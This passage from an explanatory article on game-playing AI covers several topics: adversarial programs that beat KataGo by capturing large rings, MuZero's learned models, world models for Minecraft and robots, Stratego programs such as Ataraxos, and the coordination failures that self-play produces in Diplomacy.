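| Chomp, 10 by 11 | With solver's answers | 100 percent | 60 of 60 | 83 percent |

Ordinary self-play did much better on square Chomp boards. In the sample games on 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 boards, the first player made no mistakes. The winning strategy on these boards is easy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves from one to the other. The program found this strategy from the rules. Adding one column removes the symmetry, and the program went wrong on its first move in all 60 games. The 10-by-11 board has only 352,716 possible positions,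 so size alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

Showing the program recent boards did not help in Chomp. Kong and colleagues suggest this is because a Nim move changes a single number, while a Chomp move can remove a whole block of squares and change the position in ways that comparing two boards doesn't reveal. Riis's first remedy therefore seems to depend on the structure of Nim.

The solver's answers helped a great deal, although they too followed from the rules, which a separate program had used to compute them exactly. This supports the idea that self-play was giving the network a poor training signal. Wrong results were part of the problem. In Connect Four, players that relied on self-play alone went on to win from 14 percent of the positions the solver rated as lost, so the network learned the wrong value for those positions.

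These programs were much smaller in scale than AlphaZero. Each Chomp run used only 7,000 training games, and the Connect Four program often chose a wrong opening move, which suggests that longer training would have improved it. The Connect Four test is also strict, because the solver ranks faster wins higher and a move that wins more slowly counts as a mistake. The study is good evidence that imperfect play can persist in small games after training that looks successful, but weaker evidence about what a much larger program would do.

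### How weak opponents beat KataGo

No solver can check KataGo's moves on a full Go board, but an opponent can expose its mistakes by beating it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained to do this, called an *adversary*. It started with random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with an early, weak version and moving on to stronger ones as the adversary improved. It learned only from its own moves, and in its search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

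The first successful adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. The team blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. They repeated the training and got an adversary with a different method, which also worked after they removed the block:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's wins | Games played |
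|---|---|---|
| None, network alone | 100 percent | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3 percent | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82 percent | 50 |
| 10 million | 72 percent | 50 |

The team estimated that KataGo already plays much better than any person with 4,096 simulations per move. A powerful home computer needs over an hour per move to run ten million. The adversary used only 600, and its training took about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's. A Go player who beats a champion can usually beat everyone the champion beats, but amateurs beat this adversary even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

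In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes how the adversary wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. The adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its predicted chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the very last move.

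People can use the same method. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have used ring attacks to beat several other leading Go programs, so the weakness is not peculiar to KataGo.

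### Three attempts to repair the weakness

Wu, KataGo's developer, began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. At first, 0.08 percent of self-play games started from such positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. This stopped the original adversary. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained the attackers further and found new ways to win, as they report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 65 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move. With 65,536 simulations, the attacker won 27 percent, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. Another attacker used a larger, longer ring to win 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, which also used 65,536 simulations.

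They also found one attack that doesn't use a ring. It leads KataGo to give up two stones for no benefit, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from recapturing. This attacker won 91 percent of games when KataGo used 512 simulations, enough for superhuman play, but did less well against deeper searches.

The second defence made attacks require more computation but did not prevent them. Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat each attacker it had faced in nearly every game, as long as it searched at least a little. The attacker from the final round still won 42 percent of games against the final KataGo when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations. A separately trained attacker, which used less than 5 percent as much computation as the defended program, won 81 percent of games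 when KataGo ran 512 simulations but only 4 percent when it ran 4,096.

The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, and Wu had suggested that its small pattern detectors learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays as well as the best humans with 32,768 simulations. An attacker adapted to it, again using rings, won 78 percent of games even when the program used twice that many, so convolution can't be the whole explanation.

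In their view, the remaining possible causes are AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general, and self-play is a likely cause. Suppose a network wrongly treats large rings as safe. In self-play the same network controls both sides, so the player with the ring doesn't defend it, and the opponent rarely attacks it because the network rates the attack as pointless. The ring survives, its owner often wins, and the result seems to confirm that the ring was safe. To discover the mistake, one side would have to play a series of moves that the network rates as bad. Averaging over many simulations doesn't remove such a shared error either. Nobody has tested this explanation by training an otherwise identical program without self-play, so it is plausible but unproved.

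Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the proofs depend on the learner eventually responding correctly to every possible strategy. KataGo's training covers only the strategies that arise in its own games. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough variety of attacks might make a Go program fully secure, so the main obstacle may be the computation needed to find them.

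### Strong play and perfect play

Zhou and Riis call a player a *champion* if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, and an *expert* if it finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach.

A program can be a champion without knowing the right move in every position. In Nim with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. After that, each player can only take single counters, so the rest of the game requires no skill. A program could become champion by memorising that one move. If the heap of two is still there after some of the single counters have gone, the right move is to take both counters from it when the number of single counters is even, and one when it is odd. An expert has to know this, but a program that always opens correctly may never need to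 learn it. The Chomp program that trained with the solver's answers on the 10-by-11 board, for example, made no mistakes in 60 full games but chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions.

KataGo doesn't fully meet either definition. The adversary beats it from an ordinary empty board, so KataGo is not a champion in the strict sense of doing as well as possible against any opponent. Its reputation and high Elo rating come from beating the opponents that Go players and programmers normally provide. Because a rating is an average over the games played, it can hide a serious weakness that none of the usual opponents exploits. KataGo's strength is still real, given its record against professionals at ordinary Go.

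A program that learns only from itself can stop improving while it is still missing important facts about the game. This happened in Nim and may be true of KataGo. A defender of the axiom-ceiling argument could call this a real ceiling, but the missing facts follow from the rules, and other methods found them. Bouton found Nim's with a short proof. In Go, the adversary started from random weights and had no human games. It had the rules, KataGo's network as an opponent and a seventh of the compute used to train KataGo, and it found that rings of stones can be captured.

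## How MuZero plans without being given the rules

AlphaZero, KataGo and the programs that attacked KataGo all had a perfect simulator of their game, so they could test any move exactly with very little computation. Few problems outside games come with such a simulator. A critic can therefore accept every result so far and still object that these results show little about self-improvement in other settings.

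### The perfect-simulator objection

Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) reports the objection from people who had tried to use such methods elsewhere. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, said these results all came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". A simulated arm obeys basic physics but misses the details of how surfaces touch, so a robot has to practise screwing on a bottle cap with real bottles. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, added that a model estimated from data is very different from a true one, especially when reality is complex.

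The article also lists conveniences of chess and Go that are unrelated to the simulator. Both players see the whole board, winning is a simple goal to specify, and self-play always provides an evenly matched opponent. Even with a perfect simulator, the designers of a self-driving car would have to decide how to weigh a prompt arrival against safety.

AlphaGo Zero's three-day run shows how much the simulator matters. The program played roughly a billion moves and examined around 1.6 trillion positions in its searches. If each move and each position required a physical trial lasting one second, the moves would take 31 years and the searches about 50,000 years. A program that learned to predict the outcomes of its actions could search using those predictions, and would need real trials only for the moves it played.

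The objection is that outside games, rules don't cover everything a system needs to know. A robot can't work out from any set of rules how slippery a particular cup is, so it has to find out by observation.

### A model learned from play

DeepMind's MuZero plans with predictions of this kind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions, which are neural networks trained together:

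1. *Encoding.* The function h turns the recent observations, such as the last few board positions or video-game screens, into a list of numbers, the internal state s⁰.
2. *Prediction of the next state.* The function g takes an internal state and a possible action, and returns the next internal state and the reward it expects at that step, such as points scored.
3. *Evaluation.* The function f takes an internal state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

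To choose a move, MuZero encodes the current position once as an internal state and then runs nearly the same tree search as AlphaZero. AlphaZero gets each next position from a simulator, whereas MuZero computes the next internal state by applying g to the current one and the move. It can repeat this to any depth without using the simulator.

In games that award points during play, the search adds the predicted rewards to the value of the last state it reaches. Later rewards count slightly less, by a factor of 0.997 per step in Atari games. If g predicts no points for the first action and one point for the second, and f gives the resulting state a value of 5, the sequence is worth 0 + 0.997 × 1 + 0.997² × 5, or about 5.97.

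The training data come from games that MuZero has really played. The program picks a position from a stored game, encodes it, and feeds g the next five moves that were actually played. This gives six internal states, numbered k = 0 to 5, and the training reduces the total error of the predictions made from them:

l = Σ_k (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

In board games, the policy and value targets are the same as AlphaZero's, and the reward error is left out because there are no rewards before the end of the game. In Atari games, the value target is the sum of the rewards from the next ten steps plus an estimate of the rewards after that. The last term is the same penalty on large weights as in AlphaGo Zero.

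This formula doesn't require the internal state to resemble a board, so MuZero can leave out whatever does not help it predict rewards, values and good moves. A year earlier, the roboticist Stein (2018) argued in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* that robots would need something similar. His example was a robot trying to leave an unfamiliar building, which should predict that a bathroom is probably a dead end but doesn't need to predict the colour of the tiles. Stein wanted the robot to plan in large steps, such as going to the end of a corridor, whereas MuZero plans one action at a time.

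### Which uses of the rules MuZero gave up

MuZero did not do without the game itself. It replaced the rules in the search and kept them everywhere else:

| Use of the rules | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the next position during search | Simulator | Learned function |
| Excluding illegal moves deeper in the search | Simulator | Learned policy |
| Recognising the end of a game during search | Simulator, which also gives the result | No special treatment; the learned value stands in for the result |
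| Listing the legal moves in the position on the board | Simulator | Simulator |
| Carrying out the chosen move | Simulator | Simulator |
| Scoring the finished game | Simulator | Simulator |

MuZero can consider illegal moves within its search and even continue past checkmate. But the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its games. It is also trained to keep predicting the same result after a game ends.

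The news site ChessBase went too far when it concluded from MuZero that a program can work out the rules of chess by trial and error. The game gives MuZero a list of legal moves before every real move, so it never has to try an illegal move to learn that it isn't allowed. It may also play well without having learned every rule, because its training rewards only useful predictions. And its designers used their own knowledge of the rules when they gave it the last 100 chess positions, instead of AlphaZero's eight, so that it could predict draws correctly.

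MuZero starts with much less than AlphaZero. It is not given the rules for how a knight moves or what a capture does, and it can learn the consequences of a move only from games that include that move or a similar one.

### MuZero's results

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. In Go it became slightly stronger, although its network did less computation per position. Training took a million steps of 2,048 positions each, with 1,000 of Google's chips playing the games. Schrittwieser and colleagues do not report the total number of games, but the store of recent games alone held a million. The results show that a program can plan well without being given a simulator, but because training was so extensive, they do not show whether it can learn from few trials.

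They also tested Bengio's point directly, by giving the trained programs more time per move in Go to see whether errors in a learned model would spoil long searches. MuZero kept up with AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect simulator, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as MuZero's searches in training. Go is a favourable case, though, because placing a stone changes little on the board and involves no chance.

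In the Atari video games, by contrast, longer searches helped only up to about 100 simulations per move, after which scores stayed flat or fell slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that the model was less accurate in Atari than in Go.

MuZero nevertheless set a new record across the 57 Atari games. Researchers score these games on a scale where 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is the average of human testers. MuZero's median score was 2,041 percent after 20 billion frames per game, or about ten and a half years of play at 60 frames a second. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, reprocessed old games with the latest network to learn more from each one. Its median score was 731 percent after 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play.

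In a few games, MuZero learned nothing useful from experience. It scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where human testers averaged 4,753 points. The game gives its first points only after a long series of correct actions. MuZero probably never completed the series, and a model cannot learn to predict a reward that never appears in its training data.

### Learning from less experience

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, allowed only two hours of play per game, on a set of 26 Atari games. Human testers had also had two hours to get used to each game. MuZero's median score under these conditions was 23 percent. Their own version, EfficientZero, reached 109 percent with three changes:

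- *Checking predicted states.* After each real action, the training compares the internal state that g predicted with an encoding of the screen that actually appeared. Without this change the median fell to 34 percent.
- *Predicting total rewards.* In the tennis-like game *Pong*, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to tell on exactly which frame. EfficientZero therefore predicts the sum of the rewards over several steps. Without this, the median was 55 percent.
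- *Refreshing old results.* Rewards from early, clumsy games underestimate what the program can now achieve. EfficientZero uses fewer steps from older games and searches again from there with its current network. Without this, the median was 84 percent.

The first change made the most difference because a screen contains far more information than a score. MuZero had years of play to learn from, so it could ignore most of what it saw, but a program with two hours of play has to use more of that information.

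EfficientZero beat the human average in 14 of the 26 games but did very badly in some of the others. In *Private Eye*, it scored 97 points, while the human average was 69,571. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) reports that a successor did better overall with the same two hours of play, and the paper also covers simulated robot control.

The Dreamer programs, from Danijar Hafner and others at Google DeepMind, go further than MuZero by learning from everything they see. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, whose model learns to reconstruct its observations as well as to predict rewards. A model that predicts how an environment responds to actions is called a *world model*. DreamerV3 improves its policy beforehand by practising inside its model, and does not search when it acts. The same settings worked on more than 150 tasks.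 Performance fell more when the team stopped reconstruction from shaping the model than when they stopped rewards and values from shaping it.

The hardest test was *Minecraft*, a game set in a randomly generated landscape. To get a diamond, a player has to gather materials and make a series of tools, 12 items in all. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 program found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play, without any human data. The test used a setting that made blocks easier to break, because a program that picks actions partly at random can't easily hold a key down.

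Dreamer 4 learned to play *Minecraft* without practising in the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained its world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, then let the program practise only inside that model. In hour-long attempts at the real game, it made a stone pickaxe over 90 percent of the time and an iron pickaxe 29 percent of the time, but found diamonds in only 0.7 percent of attempts. An imitation program based on Gemma 3, a general model trained on images and text, made the iron pickaxe 11 percent of the time. Imitation worked better when it started from Dreamer 4's world model, and practice inside that model improved the results further, although the model had learned how the game works from recordings of people playing it.

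| Program | Experience of the real game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | About 10.5 years per Atari game | Median 2,041 percent, 57 games |
| MuZero Reanalyze | About 39 days per Atari game | Median 731 percent, 57 games |
| EfficientZero | 2 hours per Atari game | Median 109 percent, 26 games |
| DreamerV3 | Up to 58 days of *Minecraft* | Every program found a diamond |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of other people's *Minecraft* | Diamonds in 0.7 percent of attempts |

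### How prediction errors add up

A learned model has to use its own predictions as the starting point for further ones, so small errors accumulate. Suppose it predicts each step correctly 99 percent of the time, and that errors at different steps are independent. The chance that 50 steps in a row are all correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent:

| Steps ahead | 99 percent correct per step | 99.9 percent correct per step |
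|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 percent | 99.5 percent |
| 16 | 85 percent | 98 percent |
| 50 | 61 percent | 95 percent |
| 200 | 13 percent | 82 percent |

People need about 24,000 actions to get a diamond in *Minecraft*. Even if a model predicted each step with 99.9 percent accuracy, its chance of predicting all of them correctly would be practically zero.

In practice, one error makes another more likely, because it puts the model in a situation that may never have occurred in its training. Many errors are harmless, though, such as getting the colour of a wall wrong. A harder problem is that planning favours actions the model overrates. If ten actions are equally good and the model slightly misjudges each of them, the program will pick the one it overrates most. With enough practice inside a model, a program can learn tricks that work only in that model.

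*Replanning* limits how far errors build up. After every real move, MuZero encodes the new observation and searches again, so errors accumulate only within a single search. A program that planned 50 moves at the start and used no new observations would have a 61 percent chance of still predicting the position correctly at the end. If it planned only five moves ahead and replanned after each move, the chance would be 95 percent in each search. However, replanning cannot undo a bad action, such as a robot dropping and breaking a cup.

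The value estimate also helps because it replaces the distant part of the prediction. DreamerV3 practises in imagined sequences of only 16 steps, each starting from a recorded real situation, and estimates the rewards that would come after those steps.

Fresh data correct the model itself. As a program improves, it reaches situations that its earlier games did not include, and real results there expose the model's errors. DreamerV3 therefore keeps playing while it trains. Dreamer 4 could not do this, so Hafner and colleagues used other precautions. They added a little noise to the past frames that the model builds on, to make it less sensitive to flaws in its own output. They also trained its predictions on ordinary play, not just successful play, so that it would not predict that every action would succeed. When a person tried 16 tasks inside the finished model, such as building a wall or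 rowing a boat, 14 worked. But the model could use only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes changed by themselves.

### What trials cost on a real robot

A video game can run on many machines at once, faster than real time, but a robot can't, and someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. *World-Gymnast* (2026) calls this limit on physical practice a fundamental bottleneck, and notes that hand-built simulators often don't look enough like the real world to replace it. According to *PlayWorld* (2026), robot world models therefore tend to learn from narrow data, which leaves them poor at predicting the results of unfamiliar actions.

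Several projects used world models to help robots learn more from each physical trial. In *WorldSample* (2026), robots reached 95 percent success with 50 percent fewer real steps on an insertion task and 33 percent fewer on a sorting task. The world model improved when it learned from the robot's own attempts, which, unlike human demonstrations, included failures and recoveries. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a robot trained by imitation succeeded in an average of 43.4 percent of trials across four tasks, and in 75.1 percent after further training with feedback from a world model.

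*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports how much computation it took to replace physical trials of a robot putting a cup on a plate and pushing a cube into a dustpan. Adapting the world model to one task took 100 recorded attempts and about four hours on eight high-end graphics processors. The robot's program then practised inside the model for 25 to 35 hours. Generating 24 frames of video took about six seconds, in which time Stockfish could examine 420 million chess positions. A learned simulator saves human labour, but it is much slower than a program that applies the rules of a board game.

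These successes are narrow so far. *VLAW* (2026), which improves a robot's behaviour and its world model in turn, covers five categories of task and reports an accurate model only for tasks where the robot had collected data. A world model is also not always necessary. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) cites an earlier project in which a four-legged robot learned to walk forward without one in 20 minutes of physical practice.

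The objection is right that AlphaZero's free and exact trials were unusual, and that its success does not show how fast a program could improve where trials are slow. But a program can plan without being given the rules, as MuZero did by learning a good enough substitute from play. Computation can also make up for some missing experience. In DreamerV3's tests, networks that were larger or trained more on each trial needed fewer trials to learn the same task. However, practice in a model cannot reveal a fact that is reflected in neither the recorded trials nor the model's other training data. Where a program has to observe such facts, its self-improvement is therefore limited by how many trials it can run as well as by how much computation it can use.

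## Hidden pieces in Stratego and human conventions in Diplomacy

A learned model can replace the perfect simulator that AlphaZero relied on, but chess and Go are also convenient because both players see the whole board and each faces a single opponent with directly opposed interests. In Stratego, players cannot see what the enemy pieces are. Diplomacy has seven players, who can rarely make progress without temporary allies.

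### Why hidden pieces break ordinary search

Stratego is a two-player war game on a 10-by-10 board. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows, so the opponent can see the pieces' positions but not their types. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal the types, and usually the lower-ranking piece leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag. Stratego is a game of *imperfect information*, meaning that some players have information that others lack.

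A much smaller, invented game shows what this changes. One player hides a Flag in the left or right corner, and the other attacks one corner. An attack on the left always captures a Flag that is there. The right corner is better defended, so an attack on a Flag there succeeds only half the time. The attacker's chances of success are:

| | Attack left | Attack right |
|---|---|---|
| Flag on the left | 1 | 0 |
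| Flag on the right | 0 | 1/2 |

A defender who always hides the Flag on the right, the safer-looking side, will lose it half the time to an opponent who notices and always attacks there. If the defender instead picks the left with probability p, an attack on the left succeeds with probability p and an attack on the right with probability (1 − p)/2. These are equal when p = 1/3, and the defender then loses the Flag one time in three whatever the attacker does. The attacker can guarantee capturing it that often by attacking the left one time in three. Both sides therefore do best with a *mixed strategy*, which chooses at random in fixed proportions.

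Ordinary tree search, used in the obvious way, overestimates the attacker's chance even in this tiny game. The method is to guess where the Flag is, search as if the guess were visible, and average the results over many guesses. Within each guess the search attacks the corner that holds the Flag, but a real player doesn't know which corner that is. With the Flag on the left a third of the time, the average is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, twice the attacker's true chance.

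Another difficulty is that a position's value depends on the players' strategies. In chess, the value of a position under perfect play doesn't depend on how the players reached it. Here, the value of attacking the left depends on how often the defender hides the Flag there, and a good defender chooses that frequency with the attacks in mind. Bluffing in Stratego is circular in the same way. A weak piece that advances boldly may scare off a stronger one, but "the more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it", as one Stratego researcher says in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026).

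Poker programs handle this by reformulating the game around what all players can see and assigning probabilities to everything else. The computation this takes grows with the number of hidden possibilities. A player in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible hands, whereas Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of pieces (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). DeepMind (2022) said that poker methods also don't carry over to Stratego because its games often last hundreds of moves.

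### What two-player zero-sum games guarantee

The Flag game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player game of this kind has a value v, even with hidden information. One player has a strategy, possibly mixed, that gets at least v on average against any opponent, and the other has a strategy that concedes at most v on average. In the Flag game v is 1/3. In checkers and other solved games of perfect information, v is the familiar game value, and players can secure it without randomising.

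Such a pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. A two-player zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but it makes no difference which one a program learns. If two opponents play strategies from different equilibria, the first strategy gets at least v on average against anyone and the second concedes at most v on average to anyone, so the average result is exactly v. A program can therefore train entirely against itself and still average about v or better against opponents it has never played, as long as it gets close enough to an equilibrium.

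Good play in Stratego thus follows from the rules, as it does in chess. For years, researchers did not know whether a program could find it with a reasonable amount of computation.

### From DeepNash to Ataraxos

DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego from scratch by self-play and reached the level of expert human players. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its training as a repeated cycle of three steps. The first step changes the rewards to penalize departures from a reference strategy. The second adjusts the strategy, choosing options that do better than average more often, until it stops changing. The third makes the resulting strategy the next reference. DeepNash did not search during play.

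DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon and ranked third there. Sokota and colleagues note that most strong players had left Gravon by then and that DeepNash's opponents there didn't know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, was the first to play Stratego better than any person. They released a preprint in November 2025, and *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026. The program has three parts:

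1. *Self-play.* One network arranges the 40 pieces and another moves them. Both start from random weights and learn from the results of games that the program plays against itself.
2. *Estimating hidden pieces.* A *belief network* then studies games between copies of the finished program and learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. The correct answers are available because the program controlled both sides.
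3. *Search during play.* Before each move, the program draws possible enemy arrangements from the belief network. It tries each candidate move in these arrangements, lets the move network play on for both sides, and averages the network's evaluations of the positions it reaches. It then raises the probabilities of the candidates that did well and picks a move at random from the adjusted probabilities.

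This search avoids the error in the Flag game because the simulated players choose their moves without seeing the hidden pieces. The program also stays unpredictable because the search adjusts the probabilities of moves instead of always taking the top-rated one.

The main difficulty in training was that self-play with hidden information tends to cycle through the same strategies. If the defender in the Flag game favours the right, the attacker learns to attack the right, the defender switches to the left, and the attacker follows. Ataraxos damps these swings by pulling its strategy towards random moves. Both the pull and the changes to the network start large and shrink during training. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the pull too fast, the program improved quickly at first but became predictable, which often made it easy to exploit and left it little capacity to learn more.

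They also tested different versions of the search:

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search, move network alone | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search that assumes the opponent plays at random when it estimates hidden pieces | 2,148 |
| Search free to depart from the move network's choices | 1,733 |

The last version did far worse than no search. It simulated games against an opponent exactly like itself, and with no penalty for departing from the network's usual play, it chose moves that worked only against that opponent.

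Training took 163 million games and cost less than 8,000 dollars at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's 5.5 billion games would have cost between 3 and 4.5 million dollars. The saving came partly from a fast simulator that runs on graphics processors and partly from learning more from each game.

The main test was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, who had won four world championships and been ranked first for over 600 weeks. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Good Stratego involves so much chance that top players normally beat each other only by narrow margins. According to AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the series also favoured Niemeijer in one respect, because he knew that Ataraxos played a fixed strategy and could look for a weakness over three weeks and use it repeatedly. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against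 attendees at the 2025 world championship.

Twenty games against one person tested Ataraxos less thoroughly than the computer-trained attacks tested KataGo, so it may have flaws that Niemeijer didn't find. But it is hard to doubt that it plays better than people. In Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, a program built with the same methods also won four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players.

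Ataraxos had no human games to learn from, and its training pulls its moves toward random play. Strong players found parts of its style alien. It hides its Flag in back corners that people consider hard to defend, makes some bluffs that people think far too risky, and uses some common bluffs sparingly. Its designers supplied the usual kinds of structure, including hand-made summaries of the game so far and random left-right mirroring of its set-ups.

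An even simpler method worked in a second hidden-information game, Generals.io, an online real-time strategy game in which each player sees only part of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors with no reward except winning or losing. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Hidden information makes the consequences of the rules harder to work out, but in both games self-play found enough of them to beat the best human players.

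### Diplomacy from scratch

In Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and whoever controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, all players write orders for their units in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's attack, and most attacks need support. Players normally negotiate between turns, but most research has used the *no-press* version, in which they can communicate only through their moves.

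If nobody reaches 18 centres, each player's score is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all players' squares. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score about 66, 23 and 11 percent. Seven equally good players average one seventh, or 14.3 percent.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained without any human games. Like AlphaZero, DORA learns a policy and a value network from self-play. But in Diplomacy everyone moves at once, and a player may have more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in a turn. DORA therefore replaces the tree search with a calculation for the current turn only. It collects promising sets of orders for each player, tries local changes to find better ones, and looks for an approximate equilibrium among them.

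DORA first played France vs. Austria, a popular variant with the same map and rules but only two players. In 26 games against several of the variant's top players, its average score was 87 percent, or 78 percent after a statistical correction for luck. It won all 13 of its games as Austria. In theory, training guarantees a safe strategy in such a game only if it gets close to an equilibrium, and DORA's training had not got very close. An opponent trained specifically against DORA won about 90 percent of their games.

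In the seven-player game, the team put one copy of a program among six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program built on human games, and the "human start" program began with networks trained on human games and then improved by self-play:

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0 percent |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1 percent |
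| Human start | SearchBot | 36.3 percent |
| Human start | DORA | 3.2 percent |
| DORA | Human start | 2.2 percent |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5 percent |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2 percent |

A lone SearchBot did terribly among six DORAs, though it should have done well if DORA were simply weaker. The two DORA runs are stronger evidence against that explanation. They used the same method and differed only in their random numbers, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Each run had apparently learned its own way of cooperating, which didn't work with other agents.

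### A coordination game with two solutions

This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where strategies from different equilibria work equally well against each other. But it happens easily when players have something to gain by acting together. Suppose two allies can each attack in the north or the south, and the attack succeeds only if both choose the same place. Success is worth 1 point to each of them:

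| | Second ally goes north | Second ally goes south |
|---|---|---|
| First ally goes north | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First ally goes south | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both go north, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same is true if both go south, and nothing in the rules favours one over the other.

In self-play, whether a program learns to go north or south depends on chance. If early random play favours the north by 51 percent to 49, going north scores 0.51 on average and going south 0.49. Training then shifts both copies towards the north, which raises the average score for going north further. Another run may start with a slight lean south. Each finished program scores 1 with its own copy, but programs from separate runs match only half the time, so they average 0.5 together.

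A program that always goes north averages 0.1 among people who go south nine times in ten, while a beginner who follows the majority and always goes south averages 0.9. The program could average 0.5 with any partner by tossing a coin, but no strategy guarantees more. If it goes north with probability p, it averages p with a partner who always goes north and 1 − p with one who always goes south, and one of these is at most 0.5.

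Better play in the ordinary sense doesn't help either. Suppose success in the north were worth 2 points to each ally, and success in the south 1. Self-play would then usually settle on the north. But a program that goes north among people who always go south gets nothing, when it could have got 1 point by going south.

Computation alone cannot reveal what people usually do, just as it cannot reveal whether the person in Lu's example privately picked 0 or 1. A defender of the axiom-ceiling argument can therefore rightly say that the rules don't cover this case. But the missing fact may be small. If people always go south, watching one person move once is enough to learn it.

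Real Diplomacy has many such choices, like which unit attacks and which supports. An order to support an attack fails unless it matches the attack exactly. The game is zero-sum across all seven players, but von Neumann's guarantee applies only to two-player games. With more players, two of them can gain together at the expense of a third. Even so, programs trained by self-play have done very well in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate.

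### Tying self-play to human games

If human habits are the missing ingredient, recordings of human games should supply it. Simply imitating people gives a weak player, however, because the program copies their mistakes too. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a compromise called piKL. First, a network learns to predict human moves. The program then looks for moves that score well, but pays a penalty for departing from the human predictions:

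expected score − λ × (distance from the predicted human policy)

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. After enough rounds of calculation, the probability of each action a is proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose it and Q(a) is its expected score. Suppose people choose order A 80 percent of the time and order B 20 percent, and that A is worth 0.20 and B 0.25:

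| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 percent | 21 percent |
| 0.1 | 71 percent | 29 percent |
| 0.01 | 3 percent | 97 percent |

The program plays like a person when λ is large and almost always takes the better order when λ is small. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human Diplomacy moves as accurately as pure imitation did and scored much higher.

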